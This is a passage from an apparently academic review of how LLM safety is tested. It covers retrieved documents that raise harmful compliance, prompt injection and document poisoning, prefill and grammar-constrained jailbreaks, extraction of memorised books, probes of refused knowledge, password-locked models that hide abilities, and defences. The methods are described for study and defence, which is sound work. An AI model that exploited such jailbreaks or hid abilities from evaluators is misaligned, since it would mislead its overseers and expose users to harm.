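Newer work suggests that the effect depends on the model and on what the documents are about. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 346 harmful questions to five small open-weight models. They supplied Wikipedia articles directly, without a retriever, so a poor search couldn't make a model look safe. The articles either contained at least part of the answer, covered the topic without giving the answer, or were random and harmless. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model gave the specific harmful information in a reference answer.

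| Model | No documents | Contains the answer | On topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Because an answer can match the reference without being harmful, the researchers also measured harm by a majority vote of three safety judges. By this measure, on-topic documents left harm roughly unchanged or lower in Gemma, Llama and Ministral, slightly higher in Phi, and clearly higher in Qwen. Qwen's accuracy barely rose, which suggests that most of its additional harmful answers didn't match the reference answer. An and colleagues' finding therefore held for some models but not others.

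Random documents produced the fewest harmful answers with every model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that a longer context alone does not make a model unsafe. However, the instruction told the models to answer only from the documents, and many declined because articles about gardening or birds didn't contain the answer. They might have complied if the documents had contained it. The study counts these refusals separately from refusals on safety grounds.

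Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* that the loss of safety is largely independent of what a system retrieves. On one of their sets of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia search, and 55% or 82% with web search, depending on the agent software. The gap between the two web agents suggests a complication, which is that adding retrieval also meant adding software that let the model decide when to search, so the retrieved text wasn't the only change.

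Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, varied the content of the page while keeping the software the same. They collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and rated each page on a scale from opposing the harmful act to enabling it. A judge model then scored the answers of eight open-weight models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with an unrelated page, 2.25 with a page that opposed the act, and 2.91 with one that enabled it.

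Surprisingly, a page of warnings can make a model more willing to help. Willingness increased in seven of the eight models, and the increase was statistically reliable in five. The harmful details in the answers were often absent from the page, and masking the page's topic words made the models refuse again. Nawal and colleagues therefore think that a relevant page activates the model's existing knowledge of the subject, whatever the page's stance on it. Their tests of six closed models also showed increases, but those for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet were less than 0.1 points.

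The main test changed more than the retrieved documents, because the request also included an instruction to open a page and answer from it. When the model fetched the page before it saw the harmful request, the average score across all relevant pages was 2.44 instead of 2.66. Pages with different attitudes also differed in length, source and vocabulary, so attitude may not explain the whole difference in their scores.

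### Documents that already contain the answer

Documents containing the answer had by far the largest effect in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, with 41% to 91% of answers including the harmful information. Some of that increase probably occurred because the documents supplied information the models lacked, apart from any effect on refusal. On a benchmark of harmless questions, the same five models answered 4% to 10% correctly without documents and 82% to 92% with a document containing the answer.

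BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, also included the search step. They had a model without safety training write a harmful passage for each of 520 requests, and mixed these passages with text from Wikipedia. When Llama-3-8B had ten retrieved passages in its context, a judge flagged 67% of its answers as harmful.

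A result like this depends on the retriever as well as the model. Let $r$ be the chance that the harmful passage reaches the model, $m$ the chance of a harmful answer when it does, and $b$ the chance when it doesn't:

$$P(H) = r\,m + (1-r)\,b$$

BehnamGhader and colleagues found that an older retriever, DPR, ranked the right harmful passage first for 16% of requests, while a newer one, LLM2Vec, did so for 61%. Suppose a system passes only the top result to its model, which gives a harmful answer 70% of the time with the right passage and 1% of the time without it. The system would then give harmful answers to about 12% of requests with DPR and 43% with LLM2Vec. The weaker retriever makes the system safer against these requests but worse at finding other documents, and the model itself is no safer.

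### Documents that carry instructions

Mu and colleagues describe indirect attacks, in which an attacker delivers a prompt injection or jailbreak to the model through external data. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) contrasts these with direct attacks, which manipulate the prompt the user sees, and notes that any content a system can retrieve can influence its output. Safety training may not fully cover indirect attacks. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), it supervises prompts, whereas retrieved text arrives as context and is implicitly trusted.

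In document poisoning, an attacker adds or alters documents in the collection to change the system's answers. It was the largest topic in Mu and colleagues' survey, with 28.4% of the literature. The term describes how a document got into the collection, so a poisoned document could contain instructions, a harmful answer or misinformation. With misinformation, the victim may be someone who asked an innocent question and got a wrong answer, which a test of refusals would not detect. The surveys also cover attacks that test confidentiality by trying to discover what is in a private collection.

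For an instruction in a document to work, the system has to retrieve the document and the model has to obey the instruction. Between these steps, the system assembles the retrieved passages into the model's context. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call this assembly an underexplored weak point, because the system may reorder the passages, cut them short or drop some to save space. A tester who places the document directly in the context skips retrieval and some or all of the assembly. The resulting success rate measures only how often the model obeys the instruction, and an attacker who has to get a document through the whole system would usually do worse.

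Retrieved documents can also mislead the models that check for harm. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested five models as safety filters. Each filter judged a request, or a request and its answer, first without retrieved documents and then with harmless ones added. The filters changed their verdict on 10.9% of requests and 8.4% of answers. Of the changed verdicts on requests, 72% had been right before the documents were added. The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts on answers by hand and found that 64% had originally been right. A tester who shows the judge the retrieved documents may therefore think the tested model's behavior has changed when only the judge's verdicts have. An and colleagues avoided this by giving their judge only the question and the answer.

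## Does a forced answer show what the model knows or what the tester supplied?

When an assistant copies its answer from a retrieved document, anyone can identify the source by comparing the two texts. Forced decoding makes the source harder to identify, because the answer contains both the tester's words and the model's.

In one version of the bookshop example, the novel has eight suspects and the gardener is the murderer. If a tester starts the answer with "The murderer is the gardener", the tester has supplied the fact, and the assistant may invent everything it adds about the motive. If the tester writes only "The murderer is" and the assistant names the gardener on nearly every run, the assistant already had the fact and the opening only removed a refusal. If the assistant instead guesses at random among the eight suspects, 20 runs have a 93% chance of producing the gardener at least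 once, and a tester who keeps only that run has selected a lucky guess.

The three transcripts could look much the same. To tell them apart, a tester has to know how much the intervention contributed and how often the model would give the right answer without it.

### Measuring the intervention in bits

Surprisal, the measure that the GCG search lowers by changing the input, can also show how large an intervention a forced opening is. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and the surprisals of successive tokens add up to that of the whole opening:

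$$S = -\log_2 P(\hat{y}_{1:k} \mid x)$$

A tester who forces an opening of probability 0.01 therefore supplies about 6.6 bits. Counting the bits token by token also shows which tokens needed the most forcing. Of the 10.6 bits for the bookshop assistant's five-token opening, the first token, which gets past the refusal, accounts for 10.0 and the other four for about 0.15 each.

A tester can also intervene by choosing among texts that the model wrote. Choosing one of $N$ options supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits. LINT, the search that repeatedly picked a new sentence from 1,000 candidates, made an average of 2.76 picks per question, so its choices supplied at most 2.76 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 27.5 bits per question on average. In a prompt-based test, keeping the best of 25 prompts also supplies up to 4.6 bits, even though the tester fixes no token of the answer.

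A token's surprisal can be very different from the information conveyed by selecting it. The thousandth most likely token might have a probability of one in a hundred million, which is a surprisal of 26.6 bits, but picking it from a list of 1,000 tokens conveys at most 10 bits.

Neither number measures factual content. A cheerful acceptance might come to ten bits without containing any facts. The gardener's name is the whole answer, but it comes to only three bits if the model assigns equal probability to all eight suspects.

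Selection can still supply facts if the selector already knows them. Picking one eight-digit number out of 100 million takes 26.6 bits, slightly less than LINT's average allowance. Someone who knew the combination of a safe could therefore, in principle, steer a model into "revealing" it, even if the model had never encountered it. LINT's own search could hardly have done this, because the classifier that chose the sentences scored only how well they addressed the question. The number of bits limits how much a tester could have supplied by choosing, but how much of that could be fact depends on what the selector was able to recognise.

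### Forcing an opening and waiting for it

Imagine a very patient tester who never touches the answer. This tester sends the same request over and over and throws away every answer that doesn't begin with a chosen prefix $\hat{y}_{1:k}$. Among the answers that remain, a continuation $z$ appears with probability

$$\frac{P(\hat{y}_{1:k}, z \mid x)}{P(\hat{y}_{1:k} \mid x)} = P(z \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}),$$

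which is exactly the distribution that prefilling draws from. Prefilling gives the same results as waiting and saves the wait. If the prefix has probability $p$, the patient tester needs $1/p$ draws on average for each answer kept, or $2^S$ in terms of surprisal.

A prefix fixes the whole opening of an answer at once, so the model generates the rest with its usual probabilities. Grammar masking doesn't preserve those probabilities, because it blocks tokens one at a time without accounting for how the answer would have turned out.

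Forcing a prefix is equivalent to waiting for the model to sample it only when the tokens and decoder settings are the same. If the decoder samples only from the 40 most likely tokens, a prefix that contains a less likely one will never come up, however long the tester waits. A phrase the tester types may also be split into different tokens from those the model would have used to write it. And when a tester leaves a reasoning model's reasoning empty and prefills the final answer, getting the same output by sampling would also require the model to produce empty reasoning, which is improbable and so lengthens the expected wait.

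If a model gives a thousand answers per second, a prefix with probability 0.01 appears about every tenth of a second, so users of a busy service will encounter it without trying. Forcing that prefix tests the tail of the model's own behaviour. A prefix with probability $10^{-12}$, or about 40 bits, appears about once in 32 years, so forcing it tests text that the model would practically never produce. The result still matters if an attacker can easily type that text, but it provides very little evidence about what the model does without the forced prefix.

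These figures can mislead for longer prefixes, because any long passage is improbable word for word. Forty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each also come to 40 bits, and they might form an ordinary sentence. It is fairer to compare the prefix's surprisal with that of the model's own answers at the same length. A tester who would accept any friendly opening should also add up the probabilities of all such openings, since the total may be far higher than the probability of one.

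Some researchers limit surprisal when they choose prefixes. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, had a model generate candidate openings for each harmful request and dropped any with a negative log-likelihood of 15 or more. If that is a natural logarithm summed over the whole prefix, the limit is about 22 bits, or a probability of about one in 3.3 million. On two of their four benchmarks almost no candidates passed, so they used a short stock phrase instead.

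### Memorised text

Memorised text is the cleanest test of stored knowledge, because the tester knows the exact wording of the right answer, and it is too long for the model to produce by luck. Most research on memorisation uses base models, which have no separate user and assistant turns, so the tester's passage is both the prompt and the prefill.

The standard test, called discoverable extraction, gives the model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the rest exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that greedy decoding can miss memorised text. In one example, the open-weight model Pythia 12B reproduced 36 tokens correctly and then went wrong because the next correct token ranked second, though every correct token after it would have ranked first. Sampling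 from the 40 most likely tokens instead produced the full 50-token ending with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six attempts.

If $p_z$ is the chance of producing the ending in one attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n.$$

If a model has a 16.2% chance of reproducing a passage on each attempt, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester can calculate the chance per attempt without generating any answers, by feeding the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 passages by generating 1,000 answers for each, and the two methods agreed.

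In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to 200 books and 14 models. They slid a window along each book, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is about 10 bits spread over 50 tokens, so to reach even this threshold the model must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

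To find out whether a model could reach this threshold without having memorised the text, they ran two negative controls. The first used Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It passed the threshold on one such book only in a few places where the author quotes famous texts, such as the King James Bible. The second used Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. In the example they describe in most detail, the most likely of about 62,000 passages, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, had a probability of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion.

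Lengthening the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens did not change these results. For books in the training data, longer prefixes often made much more of the text extractable. With Llama 3.1 70B, the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. A longer prefix can therefore help extract text that a model has memorized without making it seem to have memorized text it hasn't, at least when the test requires an exact match of 50 tokens.

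Most models had memorised little of most books. The extreme exception was *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost entirely from six tokens of its first line. The decoder used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and follows the most probable. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers also supplied the next chapter's heading in place of its end-of-text token. The output scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The tester therefore supplied six tokens and a few chapter headings, which cannot account for the text of a 304-page book.

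Counting only exact matches underestimates how much text a model has memorised, because a single changed comma makes a passage fail. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* reports substantially more memorisation when near-verbatim matches are counted, with large differences between model sizes and types of text.

The evidence from commercial chatbots comes from prompts alone. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. Two complied, and for the other two the researchers varied the instruction at random until one version produced a rough match to the next few words. They then kept asking for more. The table gives the best single runs for *Harry Potter*, from experiments in August and September 2025.

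| Model | Variations tried before the first match | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Choosing one attempt out of 258 conveys at most about 8 bits, and one out of 5,179 at most about 12.3, while a computer normally uses 16 bits to store two letters. The selection only got the model started on text that the model itself supplied. GPT-4.1's low figure doesn't show that it had stored less of the book, because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these results. Across the eleven copyrighted books they tried, most experiments recovered no more than 10%.

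### Knowledge that a model withholds

Harmful knowledge usually has more than one correct wording, so a tester can't measure it simply by multiplying the token probabilities of one answer. Researchers have used other methods to look for it, including some that don't require the model to generate text.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that chat models often refuse, such as the average IQ of a country's inhabitants or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They used jailbreak prompts to get a number for each country or occupation. Separately, they gave the model a harmless sentence that only named the country or occupation, and recorded the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while reading. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the jailbroken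 answer.

For Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the three models, the correlation between predicted and jailbroken answers was about 0.7 for most questions and sometimes above 0.9. It was lower for the other two. Probes trained on the base versions, which had not learned to refuse, sometimes worked on the chat versions too, so safety training had apparently left much of the information in place. The probes' predictions also correlated with the models' choices when the researchers asked which of two countries or occupations ranked higher, although the researchers needed jailbreaks to get those answers too.

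The jailbreaks had therefore at least partly brought out associations that the model already held, but they may also have added something. The predictions usually improved when the researchers took hidden states from the jailbreak prompt instead of the harmless sentence, and the paper suggests that a model may partly make up its answer in response to the particular jailbreak.

These associations may not be true. Many of the questions have no reliable answer, and the researchers trained the probes on whatever answers the jailbroken model gave. A probe can show that a model consistently associates an occupation with a low number, even if that number is nonsense or reflects a stereotype.

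Ordinary output can also lack something that a model readily produces on request. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), Shigemura asked three commercial models for stories and practical advice, and looked for problems resolved by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or similar means. None of the 300 answers contained one. When he asked directly for examples, the models supplied them in 75 of 90 trials. This is weak evidence about safety because the content is harmless and one person classified all the answers, counting doubtful cases as absent. Shigemura interprets the absence as suppression, but the models may simply prefer other endings. The result still illustrates why a tester can't infer that a model lacks an ability because it doesn't appear in ordinary answers.

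A more controlled approach is to train a model to hide an ability. Researchers train a "password-locked" model to do a task well when the prompt contains a certain password and badly when it doesn't, then try to recover the ability without the password. Because they know the model has the ability, they can attribute any failure to the recovery method. With an ordinary model, poor answers could also mean that the model lacks the ability.

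Locked models also show a limit of prefilling. Suppose the bookshop's assistant has learned to name an innocent suspect unless it sees a password. Prefilling can get past a refusal, but this assistant doesn't refuse, so a tester who starts its answer with "The murderer is" will get a wrong name. The tester might wrongly conclude that the assistant never learned the ending. It is uncertain how closely such artificial locks resemble anything that ordinary training produces.

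### Knowledge that a developer tried to remove

Developers can also use unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. A test of unlearning has to distinguish deletion from suppression, and a single greedy answer can't do this, for the reason Hayes and colleagues gave for memorised text.

Suppose a developer tries to make the bookshop's assistant unlearn a novel. Before unlearning, the assistant answers "the gardener" 90% of the time. Afterwards, its most likely answer is "I don't know", but it still answers "the gardener" 2% of the time. A test that checks only the most likely answer would show complete success, but someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting the right answer at least once.

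Repeated sampling can err in the other direction, since an assistant that has forgotten the novel may still guess. If it answers in only 16% of runs and picks one of the eight suspects at random when it does, it will also name the gardener in 2% of runs. An assistant that names the gardener that often but almost never names the other seven suspects has kept the fact. A prefix that removes the "don't know" shows the difference in far fewer runs, because the assistant that kept the fact will then almost always name the gardener, while the one that is guessing will do so one time in eight.

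### Three controls

The most informative comparison is with a model that lacks the knowledge but is otherwise as similar as possible. Give both models the same request $x$ and the same prefix $\hat{y}$, and compare the probabilities they assign to the correct answer $a$:

$$G = \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{tested}}(a \mid x, \hat{y})}{P_{\text{control}}(a \mid x, \hat{y})}$$

Suppose that after "The murderer is", the bookshop's assistant names the gardener with probability 0.8, and a control model that was not trained on the novel does so with probability 0.125. The difference is 2.7 bits, which must have come from the assistant's training. If the tester instead writes "The murderer, who had spent the morning pruning roses, is", the assistant's probability is still 0.8, but the control's rises to 0.7. The difference shrinks to 0.2 bits because the tester has now given away most of the answer.

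A perfect control rarely exists. Phi 4 differs from Llama in much more than its training data. The second control in Cooper and colleagues' study avoids this problem by testing the same model on books it can't have seen. Controls for dangerous technical knowledge are harder to design. A smaller model may fail because it reasons poorly, and a model trained on filtered data may still work out an answer from general science.

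The second control is a harmless prefix as long as the original, because forcing any text on a model can disturb it. If this prefix produces as many harmful answers as one that accepts the request, the acceptance made no difference. Running the original prefix on harmless questions with known answers checks whether it makes the model less competent, as some prefills did to GPT-OSS-120B.

The third control is to check that the answer is correct. Automated judges usually rate whether an answer is specific and appears helpful, and a confident but made-up answer can meet both criteria. Checking answers to harmful technical requests requires sensitive expertise, which is why Struppek and colleagues left this step out. Asking the question several times is a partial substitute, because guesses tend to vary from run to run. But a model can repeat the same misconception every time, so consistent answers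 don't prove that the answer is correct.

### Can the model tell which words were its own?

A tester could try a simpler method and ask the model whether it meant what it wrote. Nguyen and colleagues prefilled answers to 1,085 harmful requests in ten open-weight models, let each model finish, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" A classifier sorted the replies by whether the model said it had intended the answer or disowned it. For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about answers the models had written without a prefill.

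When the prefill had changed whether the answer was safe, the models claimed the prefilled answer as intended 25.3% of the time on average. Qwen3-14B was best at telling its own answers from prefilled ones, claiming 86.8% of its own and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. Gemma-3-4B did worse than chance, claiming 67.9% of its own and 77.1% of the prefilled ones.

Even a large gap doesn't show that a model has recognised who wrote the words, because the model might be disowning harmful content. To test this, the researchers used a harmless prefix of the same length, cut from the model's own answer to an unrelated general-knowledge question. The table shows the percentage of answers that each of five models said it had intended, across all the requests.

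| Model | No prefill | Harmful prefill | Harmless prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2 | 28.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | 40.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9 | 42.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.5 | 35.4 | 14.2 |

The Qwen models labeled harmless prefilled answers as their own as often as answers they had generated, so their apparent recognition of prefills was a reaction to harmful content. The Gemma models labeled harmless prefills as not their own even more often than harmful ones. They may have detected that the words weren't theirs, or only that an answer about photosynthesis had nothing to do with the question.

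Other results suggest that these replies depend heavily on refusal training. Editing six models to remove the internal direction associated with refusal reduced the gap between claimed natural and prefilled answers to nearly zero. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in some models, so refusal may not be the whole explanation. The wording of the question also made a large difference. When asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen models almost always said no, with or without a prefill.

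The 25.3% figure is also less clear-cut than it seems, because the classifier counted many evasive replies as claims, including ones that only restated the model's ethical principles. Among the replies to prefilled answers that it counted as claims, plain statements that the answer was intentional made up 3.3% for Llama, 10.6% for Qwen and none for Gemma.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used no harmful content. They asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for one side into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn. They measured whether the model said afterwards that some of the text was not its own (detection) and whether it returned to its usual preference (resistance).

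When the inserted text argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. It also resisted 48.6% of those insertions, often without identifying them as foreign. Across models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated. A mismatch in style mainly affected detection, and a mismatch in preference mainly affected resistance.

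These findings are consistent with the equivalence between prefilling and waiting, under which what follows a prefix has the same distribution whoever wrote it. A model can detect a prefill only from the tokens themselves, so if Opus 4.5 had, by a very rare accident, produced exactly the same uncharacteristic text, it would disown that too. Detection should therefore be easier when the prefix has high surprisal, and the experiments fit this. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when another model had rephrased it, and less often when it imitated the target model's own style. Claude Opus 4.5 also detected hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to another model's messages.

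This affects tests that prefill misbehaviour to see whether a model will continue it. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 records of seriously misaligned actions, presented as its own, and then asked who had written them, it answered "not me" in 88% of cases. They had no examples of such behaviour from the model itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own actions. A model that declines to continue prefilled misconduct might still continue misconduct it had begun itself, in its own style and for its own reasons.

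## Which safety properties does each method test?

A language model can have some safety properties without having others. The bookshop's assistant might refuse every customer who asks who the murderer is, but name the gardener when a tester starts the sentence for it. The shop can accept this if its customers can't start the assistant's sentences.

The table lists seven properties and the test for each. A model passes if the test produces little or no harmful output, and fails if it produces a substantial amount. For knowledge, a model fails if it gives correct answers that a comparable model without the knowledge could not give.

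| Property | Test that bears on it | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request as posed | Send the request unchanged | People who ask in those words will usually get a refusal | People can get harmful output just by asking |
| Refusing it across rewordings and repeated attempts | Search for prompts that work, within a stated number of attempts | Attacks of that kind and size rarely work | At least one prompt works for anyone who finds it |
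| Returning to refusal after harmful text has begun | Prefill harmful openings of several lengths | The model backs out of openings like those tested | The model carries on from such openings, though it might never write one itself |
| Staying harmless when refusal cannot be expressed | Restrict the answer to a grammar that excludes refusals | The model writes something harmless under that grammar and decoder | The model and decoder together produce harm once refusals are gone |
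| Lacking the harmful knowledge | Combine the strongest available methods, check the answers and use a control model | The knowledge is absent or hard to reach | The model has the knowledge, whether or not users can get at it |
| Handling supplied documents safely | Control the documents in the context | Documents of that kind don't lead the model into harm | They do, if they reach the model |
| Protection by the whole deployed system | Attack the public service as a customer would | The service stops those attacks | Customers can get harmful output, whichever safeguard let it through |

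### What each result leaves open

A model's answers to plain requests don't show how it will respond when a tester tries harder. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained several small models to resist prompt attacks. Their version of Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers to plain requests, and six kinds of prompt attack succeeded 1.0% of the time on average. But when an attacker could try up to 7,200 randomly altered versions of each request, at least one version worked for 14% of the requests, compared with 98% for the original model.

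Prefilling tests can overstate the risk from a model when its users can't prefill its responses. Yang and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-4-E4B gave harmful answers to none of the 313 StrongREJECT requests when asked directly, but to 82.7% after a fixed prefill. The 82.7% figure applies to anyone who downloads the weights, but not to someone using an ordinary chat app built on the model.

A model that complies under a prefill attack may still represent the request as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a model under this attack represented harmful requests as harmful just as strongly as the ones it refused. Yang and colleagues used a different measuring tool and found that this signal weakened but stayed detectable. *Breaking Refusal* also reports that inserting the model's own internal state from a refusal during the attack raised the refusal rate to 74%,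 while a random change of the same size had no effect. Preventing the early part of the answer from drawing on the prefill restored another 21 percentage points of refusals. A base model without safety training depended on the prefill in the same way, which suggests that the attack works through the general tendency to continue a text.

To isolate the effect of a prefill, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses a measure called the prefill attack rate,

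$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x),$$

the increase in compliance that the forced opening brings about. This is useful for judging a defence against prefilling, but a low value can also come from a model that needs no forcing. A model that complies with 90% of harmful requests when asked and 95% after a prefill scores 5 points. One that complies with 1% and 30% scores 29, although it is much the safer of the two by either measure.

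A model that refuses to answer is easy to confuse with one that lacks the knowledge, because neither gives the tester an answer. A model that passes every prompt, prefill and grammar test may still have the knowledge, as a password-locked model would. To rule this out, a tester would have to retrain the model on related questions and check whether the knowledge then appears in its answers.

A less familiar property is staying harmless without refusing. Suppose the bookshop's software lets the assistant output only one of the eight suspects' names. The assistant can't decline, but it can keep the secret by naming an innocent suspect. Unlike a plain refusal, this kind of safety can therefore conflict with honesty.

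When a test supplies the assistant with documents, the tester should count both harmful outputs and useful answers to innocent questions. An attacker can easily disrupt a service if an instruction planted in a document makes the assistant refuse to answer innocent questions, such as what the opening hours are.

A test on downloaded weights leaves out a service's filters, rate limits and account bans, so a failure there doesn't show that customers can get the same output. A test on the public service includes them, but its results go out of date more easily because the company can quickly change a filter without changing the model.

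### Harmless code as an alternative to refusal

This would matter less if good safety training produced all of these properties together. Each defence targets a particular property, so researchers can check whether the properties occur together by measuring the others.

CodeSpear, the attack that restricts answers to an ordinary Python grammar, succeeds because a refusal in words isn't valid Python. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* pairs it with a defence, CodeShield, which gives the model harmless code to write instead. The researchers call this honeypot code, and it consists of ordinary snippets, unrelated to the request, drawn at random from a public collection.

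For each malicious request, CodeShield trains the model to prefer a refusal in words to harmless code, and harmless code to harmful code. It does this with DPO, the method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For a request $x$ with a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\big), \qquad s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

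$P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model moves probability from the worse answer to the better one, relative to the original.

Standard safety training uses only pairs of refusals and harmful answers. The model in the earlier example answered a harmful coding request with a refusal 97% of the time, harmful code 2% of the time and harmless code 1% of the time. Standard training might raise refusals to 99.7% and leave harmful code at 0.2% and harmless code at 0.1%. If a grammar then removed the refusals and the decoder kept the relative odds of the remaining answers, two thirds of the output would still be harmful. CodeShield's pairs of harmless and harmful code directly affect the odds between the two. If they changed the split to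 0.29% harmless and 0.01% harmful, about 3% of the output under the grammar would be harmful.

The training set had 2,000 malicious requests. The researchers gave each one a written refusal, a harmful program that the model had produced under the grammar, and five harmless snippets, for a total of 20,000 pairs. They used varied snippets because a fixed response, such as a program that does nothing, is easy for an attacker to forbid. To preserve the model's general ability, they also trained it on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks.

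The table gives attack success rates averaged over the study's two sets of malicious requests. The last two columns instead show the average share of ordinary programming problems, from the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, that the model solved on its first attempt. All figures are percentages.

| Model | No grammar, original | No grammar, CodeShield | Grammar, original | Grammar, CodeShield | Problems solved, original | Problems solved, CodeShield |
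|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.4 | 2.1 | 83.1 | 5.6 | 68.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9 | 22.6 | 84.3 | 5.6 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 54.5 | 4.8 | 66.7 | 7.9 | 53.7 | 46.9 |

Under the grammar, attack success fell below 8% for all three models, compared with 46% to 77% after standard DPO. Refusing in words and staying harmless in code therefore seem to be at least partly separate skills.

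Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern. After CodeShield, it gave harmful answers four times as often without the grammar as with it. A tester who measured only the grammar condition would underestimate how often the model gives harmful answers to plain requests.

Performance on ordinary programming fell slightly for one model, improved for another and fell by 6.8 percentage points for LLaMA3-8B. Standard DPO lowered that model's score even more (8.5 points), so the harmless snippets probably didn't cause the drop. The benchmarks don't measure another possible drawback. If the model mistakes a legitimate request for a malicious one while a grammar constrains its output, the developer receives a valid but irrelevant program and no explanation.

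The researchers also tested an adaptive attack, in which a second language model rewrote the grammar for up to ten rounds to exclude CodeShield's harmless output. The success rate rose by about 5 percentage points in three of the six combinations of model and request set, to a maximum of 12.6%, and changed by less than 2 points in the others. This is encouraging, but the study scored only the final round's output. A real attacker could keep the most harmful output from any round, so the risk is probably somewhat higher.

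### Refusing midway through an answer

Qi and colleagues' extra training taught models to break off a harmful answer within its first 100 tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refuse further into a harmful answer. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, collected answers that averaged over 3,500 tokens, and used the beginnings of these answers as prefills. They searched the 50 tokens generated after each prefill for typical refusal phrases.

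After a 500-token prefill, the original Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests. A version trained with a method like Qi and colleagues' refused between 47% and 61% of the time, so the training partly carried over to prefills much longer than those in its examples. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. These figures leave out refusals that come after the 50-token window, and they count a harmless change of subject as a failure.

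Zhang and colleagues' defence uses the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Safety training has repeatedly placed refusals right after these marker tokens, so inserting them again in the middle of an answer gives the model another chance to refuse. In the "rethinking" version, software pauses the answer at regular intervals, copies the conversation so far, adds the marker tokens to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns it and ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original answer continues. In the "probe" version, a linear classifier uses the model's hidden states at the inserted marker tokens to decide whether the answer is harmful, without generating extra text.

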